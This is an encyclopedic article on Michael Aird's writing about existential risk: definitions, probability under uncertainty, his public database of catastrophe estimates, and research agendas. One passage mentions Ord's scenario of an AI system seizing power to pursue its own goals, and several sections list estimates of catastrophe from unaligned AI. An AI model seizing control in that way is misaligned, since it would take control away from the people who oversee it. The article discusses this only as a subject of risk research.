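# Michael Aird's work on existential risk estimates and AI governance

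## Aird's first writings on risk and probability, to spring 2020

Michael Aird is a researcher and grantmaker who works on existential risk, the risk of an event that would permanently destroy most of the potential of the long-term future (an existential catastrophe). People who study the subject disagree widely about how likely such an event is, and some think any probability assigned to it is meaningless. Aird compiled a public database of probability estimates for existential catastrophes in 2020 and later turned to AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use AI. His posts from the first months of 2020 dealt with the preliminary questions of what the terms mean and whether it makes sense to estimate such probabilities at all.

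Aird had been a teacher and a stand-up comedian, according to *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He said in the interview that malaria and extreme poverty first led him to care about helping others. He was new to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most), when he joined the research group Convergence Analysis. His Forum profile lists his role there as researcher and writer. The group worked on macrostrategy, the longtermist term for the study of which broad lines of effort would most improve the long-term future. Longtermists regard improving that future as a key moral priority. Aird posted on the Forum and on LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI, and often warned readers that he was collecting existing ideas more than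 offering new ones.

### Extinction, collapse, dystopia

The term existential risk, in this sense, goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* follows Ord in listing three forms: human extinction; an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation permanently breaks down worldwide; and a lasting dystopia, in which civilisation is trapped in a state far worse than it could have reached.

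Writers often confused existential risks, existential catastrophes and extinction, and Aird tried to distinguish them in the Convergence Analysis post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020). One of his examples came from a paper on engineered pandemics, which gave each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this makes no sense, because any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small. Aird asked writers to use the word "extinction" when that was what they meant.

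He also separated both terms from global catastrophe, a disaster that does very great harm worldwide but from which recovery may be possible. He used a loose definition by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, under which an earthquake that kills 10,000 people does not qualify but a pandemic that kills 10 million does. A companion post added the suffering catastrophe, an event that causes far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Some suffering catastrophes might not be existential, because on certain moral views a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness could still count as humanity fulfilling its potential.

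One of Ord's examples is a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion for ever. This is an existential catastrophe if the religion shuts off nearly everything of value that humanity might otherwise have done. It is neither an extinction nor a global catastrophe, since most of the inhabitants might approve and nobody need die for it to come about.

Aird suggested that Ord's wording refer to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. "Destruction" alone could mean total destruction, and Ord wanted to include cases where a little potential remains. Aird would put smaller permanent losses under another heading, without implying that they matter less. He also thought the catastrophe need not be sudden. For example, climate change could pass a point of no return this century but cause the worst damage much later, and the catastrophe would date from the point of no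 return.

*Existential risks are not just about humanity* (2020) discusses whose potential is at stake in an existential catastrophe. Ord had put humans at the centre of his definition because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and what they do with that capacity may benefit animals, or successors to *Homo sapiens*, as much as themselves. Aird therefore read the definition as covering the potential of humanity "or its descendants" to bring about whatever turns out to be valuable. He considered but rejected a wider definition, the loss of potential for value in the universe. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us, or might already live elsewhere, and make good use of the resources we left. Whether human extinction counted as an existential catastrophe would then depend on what other species did. Under Aird's preferred definition, an existential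 catastrophe might, in theory, not be very bad. He accepted this, partly to stay in line with established usage, and thought the matter too speculative to change how much anyone should care about the risk.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at university centres for the study of existential risk, criticised the definitions that Aird had been clarifying. They argued that nobody could run a replicable risk assessment on terms that don't specify how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. "The vast majority" gives only a rough amount and doesn't address permanence. They also argued that nobody can identify a dystopia without first deciding what is valuable, so a definition that leaves "potential" open conceals a moral view. Aird had written that which scenarios count depends on which moral theory is right, but he drew no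 conclusion about method from this. Cremer and Kemp concluded that extinction and global catastrophe should be studied separately from the ethics of the far future, since people who disagree about good futures can mostly agree that extinction is bad.

The two sides were closer on vocabulary than the tone suggests. Cremer and Kemp complained that journalists kept reporting Ord's figure for existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, the confusion Aird had warned against. The two sides disagreed about the line between existential and global catastrophes, which Cremer and Kemp called arbitrary because nobody understands societies well enough to say which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. Aird's definition survives this objection, because a definition can be clear even when nobody knows which events meet it. But his categories are much less useful for sorting actual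 hazards, since a given nuclear war might belong in either one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves still found neither complete clarity nor uniform terminology about which events count.

### Whether every chance has a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A fair die, or a cancer screening with a long record of false alarms, presents risk, because we can calculate or measure the odds. A new virus or a military intervention is said to present what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, because it is so unlike other cases that no one can give a probability. On this view, most existential risks would also involve Knightian uncertainty.

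Aird (2020), in *Risk and uncertainty*, argued that risk and uncertainty differ only in degree. A sharp division would need either some probabilities that we know with complete certainty or some about which we know nothing, and he doubted that either kind exists. Even the probabilities for a die are not completely certain, because somebody may have swapped it or wear may have tilted it slightly. Nor are we completely ignorant about a new virus, because there have been earlier viruses. Anyone can say, with good reason, whether it is likelier to kill fewer than a million people or more than a trillion. Aird added that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found forecasters who reliably beat chance on supposedly unique political events, at least over a few years. He suspected that where there was no evidence, an uninformative prior, a starting probability chosen to favour no answer, would do.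 He offered no proof, and said he was less sure about the cases of near-total ignorance than about the die.

This matters because people who believe in the sharp division often switch to a different method of deciding when they think they have crossed it. Aird took three of these methods, and the arguments against them, from the philosopher Dominic Roser. The first is to give every outcome the same probability, but the answer then depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The second, maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Almost any climate policy could conceivably end in extinction, so maximin's defenders have to consider only "realistic" results, which already requires judging probabilities. The third is to avoid options without known odds. That seems sensible when choosing between an urn with 50% winning tickets and an urn of unknown contents, but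 much less so when the known urn has only 1%. Roser compared discarding probabilities because they rest on weak evidence to a pilot with poor eyesight shutting her eyes.

One LessWrong reader objected that a casino plays long enough to profit from its small edge, while a gambler with the same edge may go broke first, so the gambler must face a different kind of chance. Aird answered that losing everything hurts more than doubling one's money helps, and that this explains the gambler's caution without a second kind of chance. Another reader thought the whole argument trivial, because every pair of words has a fuzzy border. Aird conceded much of this and said he might now write the post differently. But he replied that people who invoke Knightian uncertainty often switch to a different arithmetic, whereas people who talk about height don't do so at six feet. That reply seems right, and it is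 the important part of the argument.

*Probabilities Without Measurements* (2020) raises a harder objection. It argues that history depends on the growth of knowledge, that we cannot know today what we will only learn tomorrow, and that a probability for some future event would therefore need a distribution over possibilities we cannot list. Aird had borrowed an answer to this from Nate Soares, a researcher on AI safety. To estimate the chance that there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years, for example, one can consider whether surprises are more likely to help or to hinder, and adjust the probability accordingly. If neither seems more likely, the probability stays the same, say at 50%, though one expects it to change a good deal in later decades. This works tolerably for a question somebody can pose now, but for a catastrophe nobody has imagined, it supplies only a probability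 for "something else". Aird said he was least confident about this part of the post.

### The costs of stating a number

Roser's argument about the pilot concerns ideal reasoners. On 20 January 2020 Aird followed it with a post on the potential downsides of explicit probabilities (degrees of belief written as numbers) when the people using them are short of time and prone to error. His general answer was that the downsides do not always occur, that methods without numbers sometimes suffer from them more, and that the benefits can outweigh them. This answer works better for some downsides than for others.

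Putting numbers on probabilities takes time, so it isn't worth doing when the decision is obvious anyway, as Aird said of ordinary casino bets. The time needed is hardly a reason to skip it when much is at stake. Numerical estimates can also leave out knowledge that a looser judgement would have used, such as a practitioner's hunch, although an estimator can adjust the number to account for the hunch.

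Giving a figure like 5% may make an author overconfident, so that further research looks less valuable than it is. In response to this problem, Aird wrote that he would not put Ord's estimates into a model without representing a lot of uncertainty around them.

Another problem is the optimizer's curse, which is that the option that looks best has probably been overestimated. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10 units, and the estimates of their worth err by about 2 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 13, so whoever picks that project should expect disappointment. The curse comes from choosing among noisy judgements, so it also affects people who rank the projects by feel, and they lack the figures that would help to correct for it.

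Aird was more concerned about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. He suspected that people anchor more on figures than on phrases, though he knew of no specific evidence either way, and he still favoured explicit probabilities in many cases. The last downside was damage to reputation, since a precise-looking probability of doom can seem absurd to outsiders. The only answer to this is the general one that the benefits may outweigh the harm, and whether they do depends on the audience.

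Cremer and Kemp warned that the way existential risk researchers use expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, can create false confidence. Bostrom, for example, had multiplied a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will one day live by a tiny reduction in risk, and arrived at a value far above that of saving a billion lives. No one can check such inputs. Cremer and Kemp argued that expressing personal hunches and moral preferences as numbers makes them look objective, and that lay readers mistake the numbers for science. They suggested a threshold of plausibility to keep attention away from "highly improbable or fictional events".

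Aird's January argument is strong against that safeguard. A rule that screens out the highly improbable needs somebody to judge what is highly improbable, just as maximin did, so it still relies on probabilities, only cruder ones, without a figure that others could dispute. The argument is weaker against the complaint itself. The fact that a careful reasoner can always attach a number does not show that a newspaper reader will understand it as intended, or that anyone should use it in Bostrom's multiplication. Aird did not claim the latter. He noted that one can accept probabilities everywhere and still refuse to maximise expected value, for instance to avoid Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs the loss. A later essay, *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset*, makes the general point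 that theories of ideal rationality do not by themselves imply that real people should state numbers. Whether figures with caveats mislead people more than words do remains an empirical question, and neither Aird nor Cremer and Kemp had measurements to settle it.

Aird wrote *Risk and uncertainty* partly to prepare for a sequence of posts on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims are right. One approach he discussed treats this much like uncertainty about facts. It gives each moral theory a probability, multiplies that by how strongly the theory favours an option, and adds up the results. Cremer and Kemp object that theories that count total wellbeing tend to determine the outcome of such methods when the sum includes vast future populations. With colleagues at Convergence, Aird also wrote about downside risks (the chance that a well-meant action does harm) and information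 hazards (where the harm comes from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a pathogen).

### The reply to Ord and Yudkowsky

Ord had warned in *The Precipice* against trusting eminent scientists who dismiss a technology as impossible or far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had earlier made a similar argument that there would be no clear alarm before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Both relied on the same few stories. Aird agreed with the warning, but in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) he asked how well the stories supported it.

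In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the harnessing of atomic energy "moonshine", and Leo Szilard reportedly thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. But Ord adds in a footnote that Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way, that historians dispute the timing, and that Rutherford may have been hiding a possible weapon. If he was, the story is evidence about what experts say in public and much less about what they believe. Aird first thought that the link between the remark and the discovery made the error less striking. A reader replied that an expert whose dismissal prompts the breakthrough shows how unpredictable technology is, and Aird largely conceded the point.

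In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years he was running one. When asked at the time what he meant, Fermi said 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so Fermi may have estimated well and chosen his words badly. Another reader objected that the result is the same for a listener either way. Aird answered that asking for a number shows whether the estimate or the wording was at fault, and the exchange with Rabi is a good example of why explicit probabilities are useful.

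Yudkowsky also cited the atomic bomb project as a whole, which most of the world discovered from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird pointed out that the project was a wartime secret, whereas AI research in 2020 was fairly open, and that the British, German and Soviet governments had their own programmes. He admitted that even Harry Truman learned of the American programme only when he became president. A reader added that AI research might well become secretive before the decisive advances, which would make the comparison apt again.

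The remaining case is Wilbur Wright, who predicted in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later. The evidence is a speech Wright gave in 1908. He may have embellished or misremembered the story, or he may have made the remark to his brother in a bad moment without meaning it as a forecast.

Aird's best argument would hold even if every story were accurate. Ord and Yudkowsky probably did not choose their cases at random, since they had a point to make and knew of examples that supported it. Someone who searches the history of technology for four bad forecasts will find them whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding them barely shifts the odds between those hypotheses. If four forecasts drawn at random all failed, that would strongly support the 1% hypothesis, because the probability of that result is about 0.96 under the 1% hypothesis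 and one in a hundred million under the 99% hypothesis, a ratio of roughly 96 million to one.

One reader pointed out that if there have been only about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, then two complete surprises among them mean that at least 2% of such technologies surprise almost everyone, however the examples were found. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered. It weakens his doubts for AGI, which is what Ord and Yudkowsky cared about, but not for forecasts about technology in general. There are also ways to argue for their warning without anecdotes. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that pessimists focus on one route to an invention and forget that any other route would be enough. Aird had not looked for better examples himself, and he ended up "mostly just very uncertain" about how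 far to trust experts on the timing of new technology.

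## The database of existential risk estimates, from 2020

After arguing that people can reasonably put probabilities on existential catastrophes, Aird set out to collect the estimates they had given. On 15 April 2020, under his username MichaelA, he published *Database of existential risk estimates* on the EA Forum, with a link to a public spreadsheet. He thought it likely that most of his readers had seen estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from an informal 2008 survey of researchers. He thought those estimates had influenced his own career change.

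The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran the survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The medians for particular causes were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. The original report does not give the number of participants, but Aird found a figure of 13 in the appendix to a later review. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had already written that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had tested beforehand how well the respondents judged probabilities. Aird expected Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* to have the same kind of influence, perhaps for another dozen years.

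Aird was partly worried about anchoring, which he had written about in January. Someone who has read an estimate of 19% may settle on 15%, and a third person may then count the two figures as independent evidence. Aird hoped that a wide range of estimates would anchor readers "in many directions", so that the effects would partly cancel out. He also linked to a blank copy of the spreadsheet at the top of the post, so that readers could write down their own estimates before seeing the others.

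The errors cancel only if they differ, and Aird gave reasons to doubt that they do. He warned on the front sheet that many estimators had probably seen each other's figures. In the post he added that people who estimate existential risks tend to be people who worry about them, so more of their estimates could add anchors that err in the same direction. A reader who sees 0.05% and 50% in the same column is unlikely to treat either as settled, which is a more dependable benefit.

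### How the database works

Aird divided the estimates among three sheets. The main one is for unconditional estimates, which allow for how people are expected to respond to a risk. A second is for conditional estimates, which depend on a further assumption, and a third is for less extreme events, such as a nuclear war that civilisation survives.

Ord's estimates for nuclear war appear across all three. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying them gives his unconditional estimate of 0.1%. Mistaking the 2% for the total risk from nuclear war would overstate his estimate twentyfold.

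Each row gives the estimator, the date, what the person was estimating, the figure as a percentage and the source. Aird also recorded whether he had read the source himself, and added notes on anything doubtful. The notes quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saying of one of his own numbers, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." When a reader suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said that humans would be wiped out this century, Aird included the quotation but left the figure blank because he wasn't confident that Tipler meant a probability above 50%. He mostly left out surveys of the general public, which interested him less.

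By June 2020 the database held about 70 estimates. Aird last updated it on 1 May 2023.

One early commenter thought the conditional estimates were the useful ones. If Alice tells Bob there is a 5% chance that everyone will die of some cause, Bob may decide she is a crackpot, or he may accept the 5% as fate, since it already accounts for whatever he and everyone else will do. He might pay more attention if she said the chance was 10% unless people took the problem seriously. Aird replied that this second statement is also incomplete, because the chance might still be 10% if people did take the problem seriously. He thought unconditional estimates were useful for comparing risks, since someone who believed AI was 100 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics would have reason to choose different work from someone who believed the reverse. They were arguing about how to persuade people, and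 for that purpose Bob would learn most from a pair of conditional estimates, one with extra effort and one without.

### Four figures for AI

The estimates for AI differ widely. Besides those from Ord and the 2008 survey, Aird (2020) listed estimates from James Fodor, who had written a critical review of *The Precipice*, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who gave his on a podcast.

| Estimator | Figure | What the figure refers to |
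|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | about 10% | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI by 2120 |
| 2008 survey | 5% (median) | Human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years, by one pathway |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no period stated |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, partly because the estimates answer different questions. Fodor left out the misuse of AI and the risks of competition between powerful AI systems. He also asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously, since he gave them mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord. Shlegeris set no end date, so his 50% may cover a much longer period. But differences in wording can hardly explain the whole gap, because Fodor was answering Ord directly, over the same hundred years, and his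 estimate was 200 times lower.

Christiano's 10%, unlike Ord's, measures how much the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. A 10% chance of losing everything would reduce it by that much, but so would a 20% chance of losing half.

### Unlike time spans

Differences in time span are easier to deal with. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe over *n* years is *p*, and that the risk *r* is the same every year. The chance of getting through all *n* years is then (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which must equal 1 − *p*. It follows that

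*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Ord's estimate of one in six, or about 17%, covers 100 years, which works out to 0.19% a year (1 − 0.83<sup>1/100</sup>). The 2008 survey's estimate of 19% covers 92 years, which works out to 0.23% a year (1 − 0.81<sup>1/92</sup>). At that rate, the risk over a full century would be about 20.5%.

Converting estimates to yearly rates can reverse their ranking. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at 30% or more, which is higher than Ord's figure. At exactly 30%, though, the yearly rate is 0.07%, well under half of Ord's.

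Someone other than Aird added the columns with these yearly rates to a copy of the May 2020 version of his database. Another column in that copy lists quality weights, with 10 for the 2008 survey and 1 for Ord. Aird had hoped to make people rely less on that survey.

The formula assumes that the risk is constant over time, but Ord did not think it was. He got his 10% for AI from a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. That risk is concentrated around one transition, which a constant yearly rate does not reflect. The formula also does not make the outcomes comparable. The survey covered extinction, whereas Ord also counted unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia. If the respondents had included those, their figure could only have been the same or higher.

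### Aird's reading of Ord's estimates

Shortly before he released the database, Aird reviewed Ord's figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). He admired Ord's book and said that just learning Ord's views had shifted his own considerably. But he was surprised by Ord's statement that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". He thought that even someone who had worked on the subject for years might be uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

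A commenter explained that the factor of 3 probably came from Ord rounding many of his estimates to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two powers of ten is a factor of √10, or about 3.16, from each, so being right to within a factor of 3 is much the same as having the right order of magnitude. This doesn't resolve Aird's doubt about whether anyone knows the order of magnitude.

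Aird also could not tell what Ord meant by "unaligned" AI. Ord wrote mostly about a system that seizes power to pursue its own goals. But an AI might also make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, or faithfully serve a malicious owner. It might give people what they wrongly believe they value, or upset nuclear deterrence as a side effect of doing its job. Ord mentioned some of these dangers but did not make clear whether his one-in-ten estimate included them. Aird thought several of them might matter a great deal. If the estimate left them out, the total risk from AI would be higher than Ord's table suggests.

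Some of the less discussed entries surprised Aird more. Ord gave about one in 30 to unforeseen risks from human activity, and about one in 50 to a group of other human-caused risks that included dystopias and nanotechnology. He gave nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, which made the two vaguer categories roughly 33 and 20 times as dangerous. Aird asked whether effective altruists should therefore put more effort into broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. He added that Ord's figures measure the size of a risk, not how much anyone can do about it.

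Ord's one in six also allows for the efforts he expected people to make. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thought humanity would remove before pulling the trigger. In May 2020 Aird noted that one could read this as an estimate of two in six under business as usual, where concern and spending stay as they are, but that Ord might only have meant it as an illustration. In an interview, however, Ord directly gave the figure as "about one in three". A later version of the database lists it on the conditional sheet. An author whose overall estimate is higher than Ord's may agree with him about the danger and disagree only about how people will respond.

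### Doubts about the methods

Aird took many of his entries from the appendix to a review by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which compared ten methods for estimating existential risk. They rated each method on its rigour, how it handled uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results were. Every method scored low on at least one criterion.

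Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, scored very low on ease of use but high on everything else. Simple extrapolation from past events is easy but fragile. Two groups of researchers who applied the same simple model to laboratory-made influenza reached probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Asking several people can improve on a single opinion, but only to the extent that they judge independently, which is hard to ensure at a conference.

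Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods such as the Delphi technique more often. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over one or more further rounds. Beard and colleagues also complained that researchers kept repeating badly made estimates when better ones existed, and wrote that an estimate does not deserve to be repeated merely because someone has made it.

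That is an awkward principle for a database meant to include every estimate Aird could find. David Kristoffersson, his colleague at Convergence Analysis, raised a similar concern in the comments, that poor estimates might swamp better ones, and Aird tentatively agreed. His notes often show how little thought went into a figure, but he did not rank the entries, so a careful study gets the same space as a remark on a podcast.

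Aird recommended the review and highlighted one method it describes, in which a person states how much each piece of evidence counts for and against human survival so that others can see where they disagree. He also questioned the appendix's claim that the 2008 survey set no time frame for its questions about particular causes. He thought this was wrong based on the survey's wording, but he wasn't certain.

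Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote the formal reply in the journal *Futures*. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) separates the probability that an event happens from the probability that, if it happens, it does enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe. The risk is the product of the two, as in Ord's 5% and 2% for nuclear war. Baum also found that the easier methods generally give poorer results, and argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability.

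Aird wrote a short post about Baum's paper. He liked the division but thought it left one uncertainty implicit. Even if researchers knew exactly how much damage a nuclear war would do, they would not know how much damage civilisation can recover from. Nobody knows whether the collapse of every state and the death of 99% of the population would be enough to prevent a recovery. Aird suggested giving this threshold its own range of probabilities, though he acknowledged that Baum's second probability could include this uncertainty. Beard, Rowe and Fox answered Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease but argued that researchers could readily improve on both.

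### What people did with it

An early use of the database was in an essay on the philanthropic discount rate, the rate at which donors should count later spending as worth less than spending now. The rate depends partly on the yearly chance of extinction, since money saved for the future is worthless if nobody is left to spend it. The essayist agreed with Aird that rough estimates are worth making, but argued that a risk of 0.2% a year could hardly persist. At that rate humanity would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting another 10,000 years, which seemed suspect to the essayist because humans had already lasted 200,000.

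Aird answered that humanity's long record of survival is evidence mainly about natural dangers. One published analysis of that record put the natural extinction rate at probably less than one in 87,000 a year. A current rate of 0.2%, or one in 500, would mean that human activity had multiplied the risk by at least 174, which he found far from absurd. He agreed that such a rate could not continue for long without humanity dying out. His answer is persuasive, because surviving the Stone Age is very weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. In the same exchange he put the chance that people like Ord were "basically right" between 5% and 90%.

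In February 2021, Risto Uuk wrote that he was using the database in a project on existential risks and the European Union's role in reducing them, for the Foresight Centre, a think tank at the Estonian parliament. The database had led him to a couple of sources he had not seen before.

The database also supplied entries for Metaforecast, a site for searching forecasts from many sources. The site needed one number per question, but many of Aird's entries were ranges or remarks. In one stored Metaforecast file, a range of 0.1–1% for existential catastrophe from AI became 5.5%, which looks plausible but is ten times the midpoint. A range of 33–50% became an impossible 4,150%, with a probability of minus 4,050% that the catastrophe would not happen.

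In May 2021 Aird wrote that, if he were writing the post again, he would discuss hedge drift, the gradual loss of a claim's caveats as others repeat it. He thought his database might encourage this by drawing attention to numbers and away from their wording and context. The term fits the 3% entry better than the 5.5%, which was a conversion error and had the original range and Aird's notes in a description beside it. The 3% came from an estimate that extinction risk in the next century was "probably at or above 3%", and anyone who used only the column of probabilities would not have seen that qualification.

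When Aird reviewed the project in December 2021, he still thought it was one of his most useful posts, and found it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed before, given how simple it was to make. He had made it within four months of his first post on the Forum, and took this as a sign that other newcomers could do similar work. He thought the post itself was too meandering and self-doubting. He had since learned how to improve the format while working on a database of nuclear risk estimates, and he offered to replace the original with a better version if somebody made one, possibly for pay. The invitation was still on the front sheet in 2023.

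### Which figures to consult now

The database is a record of what people thought up to 2023. A better starting point today is *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It goes through the hazards one by one and makes clear how little evidence there is for many of the figures. On AI, it cites a survey of 2,778 researchers, published in 2024, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Those percentages are shares of respondents, so they can't be compared directly with the 5% or 10% in Aird's table. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

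For the overall risk, however, Ó hÉigeartaigh still gives Ord's one in six and the 19% from the 2008 survey, and notes that the two figures are similar. Aird had warned in 2020 that such agreement might reflect anchoring, since the survey came from the institute where Ord worked. Aird's prediction about Ord has held up so far, and the survey he hoped to make less influential is still in use. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced another set of figures, and in June 2026 a post on the EA Forum applied a model of the optimizer's curse to the question of whether the top estimates are 50,000 times too high.

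## Research agendas and nuclear risk, 2020 to 2022

While Aird was building his database of risk estimates, he was also collecting other questions that people trying to protect the long-term future need to answer, and looking for ways to get more people to work on them. From November 2020 he studied nuclear risk at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, where he could try to answer some of the questions himself.

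### Crucial questions

In July 2020 Aird published *Crucial questions for longtermists* for Convergence Analysis, drawing partly on earlier work by his colleagues Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson. A question is crucial in this sense if its answer could greatly change someone's view of what to work on. Aird included questions that longtermists answer differently in ways that affect their strategies, questions where learning more might change someone's strategy, and questions that some longtermists seemed never to have noticed. He left out questions they all agreed on and mostly set moral philosophy aside.

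He broke each large question into smaller ones that help answer it. For example, whether a donor should give money now or invest it and give later depends partly on how "leverage over the future", roughly the good that a given effort can do, will change over time. That depends on whether people will learn more about what to do, whether others will stop neglecting the same causes, and whether some opportunities will disappear. It also matters whether people are biased towards thinking their own period unusually important. One way to find out is to ask how often people have been wrong about this before.

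The timing branch also covers how well one can pass resources to the future. This depends on investment growth, the risk of expropriation, and whether the people who inherit the money will use it as the donor wished. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year, with a 1% chance each year of losing everything to expropriation. Its expected value rises by a factor of 1.05 × 0.99 a year, so after 20 years it is about 2.2 times the original sum. Waiting then does more good if a pound in 20 years does more than about 46% of the good it would do today. Two donors who agree about the investment may still disagree about how much good a pound will do in 20 years, and the breakdown helps them discover this. Aird published a longer post on timing in August.

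Aird hoped other people would answer the questions, add to them, or build models that let readers enter their own numbers. His questions about recovery from a collapse included how small a population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. One early correction came from a reader with a background in population biology, who thought bad luck, a harsh environment and the loss of cultural knowledge would probably endanger a small population more than inbreeding would. Aird had already suspected that genetics was not among the main factors, and said he had left the others out because he knew little about the field.

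### The directory and the reading lists

On 19 April 2020, four days after he released the database, Aird posted *A central directory for open research questions*, which collects other people's lists of research questions. It covers AI, pandemics, animal welfare, philosophy and other subjects, though a reader complained that it had very little on global health. Aird kept adding to it until December 2022. Another reader suggested putting the lists on the website of Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose thesis topics. Aird wrote to the organisation, which then added them.

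The directory includes Aird's own lists of history topics worth investigating and of questions about moral circles, the range of beings whose interests people take into account. His crucial questions also have a branch on dystopia, which covers separately how likely a global totalitarian regime is to arise and how likely it is to last long enough to be an existential catastrophe. One question there is whether a world government would make such a regime more likely while reducing other risks. Aird also kept open documents of notes and links, and in *Questions that are maybe worth including somewhere* he put asterisks beside works he had not properly read. He thought longtermist research was scattered across so many papers, blogs and podcasts, often with different terms for similar ideas, that newcomers struggled to form their own views. He meant the collections to make this research quicker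 to find and to clarify which beliefs lay behind people's priorities.

The directory had less effect than Aird had hoped. In December 2021 he wrote that he did not know for certain of anyone who had used it to choose a research project and then finished that project. It had influenced two later collections, one by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but he saw no clear effect from those either. One reader said they sometimes returned to the directory when deciding what to research. Another, who had published a similar list that nobody had taken up, thought that even small contributions to research were intimidating and slow. This reader wrote that it is hard to work alone on somebody else's problem when it's unclear why "subquestion 3.5.1" should be the one to choose.

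### Why questions and researchers failed to meet

Aird had been working on this problem since the spring of 2021. In a series of posts, *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), he considered how people come to do research on the problems that effective altruists care about. There were many open questions, many people who wanted to work on them, and funders willing to pay for good work, but these were often not matched with one another. Rethink Priorities had recently received about 665 applications for roughly 10 summer internships. Aird and his colleagues were fairly confident that, with somewhat more money and management capacity, they would have been happy to hire some of the people it rejected.

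He thought the main shortage was of people who could assess, train and manage newcomers. He wrote in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* that some people who would make good researchers never apply or cannot get a position, while others keep trying when they would do more good in other work. Those who try research on their own often choose a minor question, frame it badly, or have no clear idea who should read the result. Lists of questions seldom help, because they rarely make clear which questions matter most or where to start.

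A commenter objected that every field has some bottleneck, and that the bottleneck was now a shortage of good projects. The commenter quoted several grantmakers, one of whom thought mentoring was more of a constraint than assessment. Aird replied that the grantmakers' remarks were more mixed than the quotations suggested. Neither Aird nor the commenter had systematic evidence. Aird had spent about 50 hours on the posts but acknowledged that he had not interviewed or surveyed the people they were about.

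Aird listed 19 possible remedies in a very rough order of promise, with larger and better research organisations at the top, followed by training programmes and more capacity to evaluate grants. Providing more money came near the bottom. One remedy was an improved directory, a database that anyone could edit, with information to help people choose and carry out a project. Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher whose 50% estimate appears in the 2020 database, was pessimistic about this idea. He argued that research goes much worse without a mentor, and that people with mentors would have less need of a database. By December 2021 Aird had stopped promoting the idea and was concentrating on mentorship and training.

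Aird advised aspiring researchers to try the work on a small scale, for example by spending ten hours on a blog post, without waiting for permission. This lets people test whether they enjoy research and are good at it, and gives employers something to judge. He also wanted them to think early about who might use the result. He thought that many people capable of research should do something else, and that a good training scheme would help them find that out sooner.

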